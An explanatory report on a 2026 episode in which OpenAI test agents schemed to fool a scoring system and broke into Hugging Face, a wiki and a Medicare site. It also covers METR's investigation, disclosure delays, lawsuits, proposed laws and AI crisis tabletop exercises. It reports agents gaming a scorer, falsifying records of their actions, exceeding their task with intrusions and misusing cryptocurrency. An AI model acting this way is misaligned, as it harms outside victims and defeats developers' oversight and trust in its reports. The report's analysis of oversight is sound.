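OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own accounts.

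They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had started with tasks that were impossible to complete. These agents looked for a way to fool the software that scored the test, shared what they learned, and broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task. The attack was also pointless, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

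OpenAI (2026) first said that the models went to Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR later concluded that stealing answers was a less important motive than learning how to trick the scorer. The second motive is more worrying because someone who relies on an automated score can't correct for a model that has learned to corrupt the score.

OpenAI gave METR generous access in some ways. It first offered two days, then invited the team back twice and provided far more data when the team pointed out gaps. The researchers read or searched about 1,300 records of agents' work and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI staff. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

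The investigation also had serious limits. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which covered OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the warnings. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions.

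According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would need access to every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff and a search of the training data. At OpenAI, investigators got the interviews and nearly complete records, but they could not run the main model, and the training was out of scope.

The researchers also had little time. Even if all three worked on all six days, each would have had to read about 72 records a day, and a single record could run to millions of words or word fragments. They had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR found several mistakes in these agents' analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. The main counts are probably sound because the team checked them against the message board, but the details of the attacking agents' motives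 are less certain.

### What came out later

On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an abandoned German wiki for software developers. They found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, and reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

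Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* recounts that OpenAI had known about the wiki and chosen not to disclose it. The company explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may have been true, but outsiders could not judge the explanation until someone else found the posts.

Later that month OpenAI published six more cases and a procedure for reporting others. Any employee can now flag a case for publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. By mid-October the company had disclosed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that the company had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case an agent paid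 for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had tried to block it.

The Australian case shows how long a company can take to report such a breach. On 19 June an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurer. It saw unpublished statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it.

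OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's email to the government went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not hear for nine days. Albanese called the delay and how OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the breach. The government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

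### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safety precautions and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The complaint also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, over four times the number on its public list a month earlier. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

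California is suing under two broad laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalty would be $400,000, which would have little effect on them. The court could count many more, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

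CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to its published reports and said it had cooperated with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's point about other companies is a fair argument for common rules, but it is a weak defence against the charge that OpenAI ignored warnings about its own agents.

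### Which checks work without the company's consent

Independent evaluators such as METR depend almost completely on the consent of the companies they investigate. A company can refuse them entry or decline to invite them again, and METR admits that this affected its work. It says it was aware while editing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. The private analysts who watch nuclear sites have a similar problem with satellite companies, but they can sometimes buy pictures elsewhere, whereas only OpenAI could have supplied its records.

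Published safety ratings need less cooperation from companies. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*, and none scored above C+ in 2025. The graders can read public documents but rely on companies to volunteer anything else. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, and a rater could give the company credit for that policy without knowing about the wiki.

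Employees can speak without the company's permission, but they often suffer for it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could end humanity by the end of the decade, which led other former AI workers to explain why they had left. Such warnings draw attention but are hard to check. A specific report would have been more useful in June, when some of OpenAI's staff knew about the message board. But an employee who reveals a particular incident is easier to identify and may be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

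Victims can disclose an attack without anyone's consent. Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it without knowing who was responsible. It later published a 23-page account, which added to the pressure on OpenAI to explain itself, as Fortune (2026) reported. But this check works only for victims with good security. Australia's government did not notice its own breach, and an abandoned wiki had nobody monitoring it. Outside researchers found what these victims had missed because the agents had left messages on a public site, and the episode might still be secret if the agents had used a private one.

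Courts and regulators can demand documents without a company's consent, but getting them takes time. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. A judge can order the company to produce more, but by then newer models will probably have long since replaced the ones involved. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that also want answers from the company.

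On this evidence, voluntary access has produced the most detailed account of what the agents did. METR could not have reconstructed 1,200 agents' conversations from outside. But checks that don't need consent exposed things OpenAI had not volunteered, and it would probably not have published the wiki episode in September if other people hadn't found it.

### Reporting duties and the bills before Congress

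California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk.

Under the definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face or Medicare. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their actions, apparently to fool the scoring software rather than people, so lawyers could argue over whether this qualifies. The reports go to officials and remain confidential,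 and the act does not require the developer to tell the victim.

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover a research model that OpenAI never released.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They go well beyond a duty to report, because the government could act before any harm occurred. None would override stronger state laws.

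The proposals differ in which of the two cases they would have affected. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would give the government a formal role in decisions like the one about Mythos, but would not by itself have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was only testing the model responsible. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without instruction. Under the draft, an official inside OpenAI might have heard about the message board in May, and Hugging Face would have a clearer route to compensation. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards.

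### Objections to tighter rules

One objection is that companies will disclose fewer incidents if they are punished for disclosing them. OpenAI found many of its incidents by searching old records of its agents' work, and a company that expects to be sued over each incident it finds has a reason not to search. Aviation regulators deal with this by treating honest mistakes more leniently when people report them promptly. An AI law could do the same and reserve its heaviest penalties for companies that conceal an incident or fail to monitor their agents.

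Publishing too early can also help attackers, because an account of a break-in may reveal an unrepaired flaw. This is a good reason to tell the software's maker, the victim and a regulator first and the public a few weeks later. It does not justify the month Medicare waited, since the flaw was Medicare's.

Critics also distrust companies that ask for regulation. In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks has a point about licences and long assessments, which the largest companies can afford most easily, but requiring companies to tell people when an agent has broken into their computers would cost very little by comparison.

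Trump's own concern is competition. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any robust regulation. Waiting for approval could slow American companies, especially if the regulator had too few people able to test the models, but having to report incidents would barely slow them.

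A reporting law would also need officials ready to act on the reports they receive. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and the government then took another five days to confirm the flaw and nine to inform the prime minister's office.

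## What scenario exercises show

A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. A facilitator describes what has happened, the players discuss what they would do, and the facilitator tells them what happens next. Companies use these exercises to rehearse ransomware attacks, as Hurley explains in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, and governments use them to rehearse wars and epidemics. Governments and AI companies now rehearse AI disasters too, because nobody has yet had to manage one that disrupted a whole country.

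A single exercise session may be enough to reveal a gap in a plan, for instance that no one in the room knows who is allowed to shut down a data centre. People also treat exercises as evidence of how officials or companies would behave in a real emergency. Predicting that is much harder, and would take players who resemble the real decision-makers, a realistic story and many repetitions.

### How a "Day After" exercise runs

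RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has run hundreds of AI games in a format it calls "Day After", according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the format.

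A session lasts two hours and needs 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. In many games they play the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. The player acting as treasury secretary represents the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting.

The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present, and has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. They ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and decide what to recommend to the president. In the second, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first answers. Some groups also work backwards to find what could have prevented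 the crisis.

Notetakers record which questions the players' decisions depended on and which capabilities and prewritten plans they wished they had. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and publish a report.

The game mostly produces a list of things the players lacked. RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the game can't show whether a decision from the first turn would have worked.

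### A state-backed model in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Senior officials in three European countries have played a version of this game. RAND's European branch developed it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The results are in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each session, all 15 to 20 officials played members of their country's cabinet.

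The scenario involved FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public backing and state funding. In the first turn, criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had to decide whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem for the cybersecurity agencies. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating which it was instead of responding.

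The officials also had to decide how to treat the developer. Acting against it would mean admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product, and would damage a company the country had hoped to rely on. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them, including a voluntary risk assessment that might be biased in its favour.

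In the first turn, the government had some influence because the developer could restrict its own model and had reason to keep the state's support. The government lost this influence in the second turn, when a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download and run that model, and a developer can't cut off a criminal who already has a copy.

Without a gatekeeper to rely on, a government has to protect the likely targets. But the officials' national agencies had no basic assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Players found that specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad public warnings or silence. They debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.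 International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

The officials wanted to settle much of this beforehand, with agreed thresholds, regular reviews of cyber defences and their own technical experts. Shamir and colleagues add that public funding and government contracts could give a state leverage to get more information from developers.

Some of these findings are more reliable than others. If a group of senior officials can't say when a cyberattack becomes a national crisis, their government probably has no well-known rule for deciding. The finding about the developer partly reflects how the scenario was written, because the players had no independent evaluator. The UK institute that helped create the exercise also exists to provide that kind of evaluation. But the real break-in at Hugging Face, ten days after RAND published its findings, also left outsiders dependent on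 OpenAI's records.

Nobody played the developer, so the scenario set its behaviour. The exercise therefore showed how much the officials would need a company's cooperation, but it could not show whether they would get it.

### What the other exercises found about companies

Dependence on companies was even greater in Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025. The scenario opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators find that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

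Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the infected machines but found that the government had little ability to do so. It would have to work with the companies, some of them abroad, that made, sold and operated the machines. It would also need information about the agents from the owners of the affected networks, and perhaps people from AI companies who could analyse the agents. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines. Two groups discussed the security and civil rights problems this might cause. One security risk is that an attacker could use the switches too.

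The players' choice of response also depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they thought the United States should treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for trouble around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they wanted a quick way to identify an attacker. In the meantime, they preferred measures that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

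Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. A leading American company then announces that it has reached a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support. Players had to judge whether the company's claim was true. They often favoured investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

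FlowGPT's developer had a reason to play down what its model could do, while the company in Two Moonshots had a reason to exaggerate. A government that can't test models itself could be misled by either, and assuming that companies always understate the danger wouldn't correct for the bias.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which non-state actors are mainly a threat. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups then race to get similar weapons. Players debated whether it was better to restrict AI models or to watch particular groups, the same question that divides Montague from supporters of DNA screening. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would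 help no matter who had released the virus and would also help against natural epidemics.

In RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario, players act as leaders of companies and civil society groups. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games of this scenario and another about an economic crisis, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight and capture the political process. They also feared that AI would displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. The paper recommends that governments test advanced models themselves and write plans for dealing with dominant AI companies, with measures ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention.

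The summary merges the two scenarios, so readers can't tell which players were worried about corporate power. The worry would be more striking from people playing company executives than from people playing the officials who have to control them. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, and people reviewed the result. The Business and Civil Society scenario also appears in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which also covers 26 games. Adding the two totals would probably count some sessions twice.

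Intelligence Rising, which is not a RAND game, gives companies a larger role. Teams play states, mainly the United States and China, or AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and all try to develop radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as free-form role-play, and a workshop in Oxford gave it a fixed structure in 2019. Facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024 found that races between teams were destabilising and that companies' interests often conflicted with their governments'. Teams reached international agreements, but these were often fragile.

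This game is better suited than a cabinet game to studying competition, because at least one player defends a company's interests. But the game's premise is a race, so the players' racing is weak evidence that real companies must race. The agreements are more interesting, because players had to find reasons to make them despite the rivalry in the story. The findings also come from the facilitators' own experience of running the game, and they may have more readily remembered the sessions that fitted their expectations.

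### Event 201 and the real pandemic

On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held a pandemic exercise called Event 201 in New York. Fifteen players, including executives from Johnson & Johnson, Marriott and Lufthansa, responded to a fictional coronavirus that spread from bats to pigs to people and killed 65 million in 18 months. The first reports of Covid-19 came from Wuhan about ten weeks later.

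In January 2020, the hosts had to explain that they had not predicted the new outbreak. Their scenario's resemblance to it was less surprising than it seemed, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses were a danger. Conspiracy theorists nevertheless took the exercise, part of which had dealt with misinformation, as proof that somebody had planned the pandemic.

The scenario was too pessimistic about what companies could do, because it assumed that no vaccine could be ready within a year. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. This was possible partly because of earlier publicly funded research, and governments had reduced the commercial risk by ordering doses in advance.

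The hosts were more successful at finding gaps. That January they published recommendations urging governments and companies to plan how to use companies' essential capabilities in a pandemic, build up international stockpiles and keep trade moving. Governments had not made such arrangements. By April about 80 of them had restricted exports, mostly of medical goods, and when vaccines arrived, rich countries bought most of the early doses.

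The exercise therefore exposed weaknesses in the arrangements between governments and companies, even though its assumption about how fast vaccine makers could work was wrong. The warning came too late to be of much use, because even a government that accepted every recommendation could not have built a stockpile or negotiated a trade agreement in the few weeks before the virus arrived.

### Three roles for business and civil society

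In June 2026, RAND researchers set out what companies and civil society could do about advanced AI without waiting for new laws. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, give them three roles:

- **Managing risks in development and use.** AI developers, cloud companies and businesses that use AI for high-risk work would have dedicated risk teams, formal routes for raising an alarm and a documented case that their systems are safe. A small business might only name an executive responsible for AI, list its uses of AI and make sure a person can override important decisions.
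- **Rewarding safety through markets and networks.** Large customers, investors, insurers and industry groups would favour developers with good safety practices.
- **Supporting social stability and public trust.** Employers, unions, charities and community groups would help people through changes at work, strengthen local resilience and provide credible information about AI.

This framework draws on five RAND exercises, a literature review and interviews, so its agreement with RAND's games is not an independent test of it. The games are still useful for finding its weaknesses.

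The exercises show non-state actors most clearly as responders. In Robot Insurgency, the government could not shut down the machines or understand the agents without companies' help. The European officials' experience also shows that a risk team inside a company is limited because it reports to that company. A formal route for raising an alarm might have helped OpenAI act on its early warnings, but it would not have let the government or Hugging Face check OpenAI's account.

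The exercises offer much less support for the second role. Insurance and purchasing rules change behaviour over months or years, while the players have two hours to manage an emergency. The European exercises suggest that a large customer can demand information, but the customer was the state. Their second turn points to a harder problem, which is that an insurer can raise the premiums of a company that sells an unsafe model, but this does nothing about a criminal who has downloaded one for free. The rules on buying DNA are better evidence for market incentives than any of these games.

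The case that non-state actors can be threats rests on players' beliefs about people who didn't take part in the exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, then attacks AI infrastructure. Players concluded that hostile propaganda works because people already distrust the government and AI companies, and that state and local officials might face the trouble first. These conclusions are plausible, but the public existed only as part of the scenario. The players were former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, who could only give their opinions on how residents of an angry town would act.

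Robot Insurgency has a clearer example of this problem. In two of the four runs, the players discussed how the public would react, and in the first turn they concentrated on preventing panic, which Quarantelli found to be rare in real disasters. Later, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed, and they did not reach agreement. A pastor, a union organiser or one of Sudan's kitchen volunteers could have told them what people can do for themselves and what they would need from the government.

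Local and religious groups are largely missing from the published descriptions of these games. In an exercise without such groups, health officials might well have approved the burial procedure that led some West African families to hide their dead from Ebola teams.

Other exercises include more of the people who would have to respond. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) is a wargame in which security officials, emergency managers and private companies that run infrastructure face attacks on American banks, ports and power grids during a war over Taiwan. It concludes that emergency systems meant for a short disaster in one region could break down if several systems failed at once and the crisis dragged on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Dallas Strategic Simulation AAR* describes a similar exercise. It found that business plays a critical role, which is a predictable conclusion for a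 business group. It also found that coordination breaks down fastest when it is most needed and that people have to build it in advance, which fits the experience of Sudan's volunteers.

### AI companies rehearse the aftermath

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been holding their own exercises to work through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event, according to an October 2026 Axios story republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but said it did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

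The companies are preparing for a public and political revolt as well as for the attack. Axios reported that the work focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after an attack. The planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut down AI but would struggle, because so much of the economy now depends on building it and anyone can already download capable open-weight models.

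A company is sensible to prepare for an accident involving its own product, and legislators will need technical advice. But a company that is partly to blame for a disaster has a strong interest in which laws follow. It would also come to the first emergency meeting with rehearsed arguments, while the officials, if they were like those in the European exercises, would still be debating whether there was a crisis. Outsiders can't tell how much time companies spend in their exercises on restoring services or warning victims, because the companies, unlike RAND, have not published them.

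Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Their expectation may be well informed, but the exercises don't provide further evidence for it, because people rehearse scenarios they already think are possible.

### Gaps and predictions

Girven, one of the researchers behind RAND's games, has written that their goal is "not prediction but preparedness". By the autumn of 2025 his team had run 52 sessions, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. He describes the results as a growing body of evidence about how people reason and sometimes falter when technology moves too fast for them. This claim about behaviour needs stronger evidence than a list of missing plans does.

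One difficulty is the number of runs. Suppose that only half of all possible groups would raise a certain point. The chance that every group in a small set raises it is:

- three groups: 0.5³ = 12.5%
- four groups: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%
- ten groups: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

A point that came up in all three European sessions could therefore easily be less universal than it looks, while chance would be unlikely to explain much of the agreement on a point that came up in all ten runs of Viral Uplift. But repeating an exercise doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. All the groups hear the same story, and if rogue agents have spread across the world in that story, the groups will nearly always ask for international cooperation.

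The exercises also share a bias in how they choose players. RAND found its Robot Insurgency players through government offices that deal with AI or national security, recommendations from people it had already invited, and its own experts. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, and only seven were current or former senior government decision-makers. In Two Moonshots, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI, while those who worried most about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. The recommendations therefore depended heavily on who played.

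A finding is more persuasive when very different groups agree on it. Eleven of the 12 players in the third run of Robot Insurgency were analysts, and all 11 in the fourth were current or former government officials. Both groups wanted to shut down machines and doubted that the government could do it. Their agreement is fairly good evidence of a gap in the government's capabilities, even from only four runs.

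Players also face no real political consequences for their decisions. A minister who turns against a national AI champion may lose an election or a career, so real officials may be more hesitant than players to do so. They may also accept a developer's reassurances more readily, because believing them would spare the government an embarrassing admission. An exercise can show that this temptation exists, but not how many people would give in to it.

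These weaknesses matter less when an exercise is used to find gaps. If players ask for a list of vulnerable power stations and nobody can produce one, someone can check afterwards whether the list exists, even though the attack was invented and half the players were researchers. A gap that depends on someone's behaviour, such as a company refusing to help, is harder to check, and a contract or a law would be a better safeguard than the outcome of a game.

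Better design could make the games more useful as evidence about decisions. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. If RAND assigned people at random to the old and new versions, any consistent difference would show what that ability changes, at least in a game. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed, complained that companies often hold an exercise because they have heard it is a good idea and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Organisers can instead decide beforehand how to measure success, for example by how quickly a warning reaches the right person.
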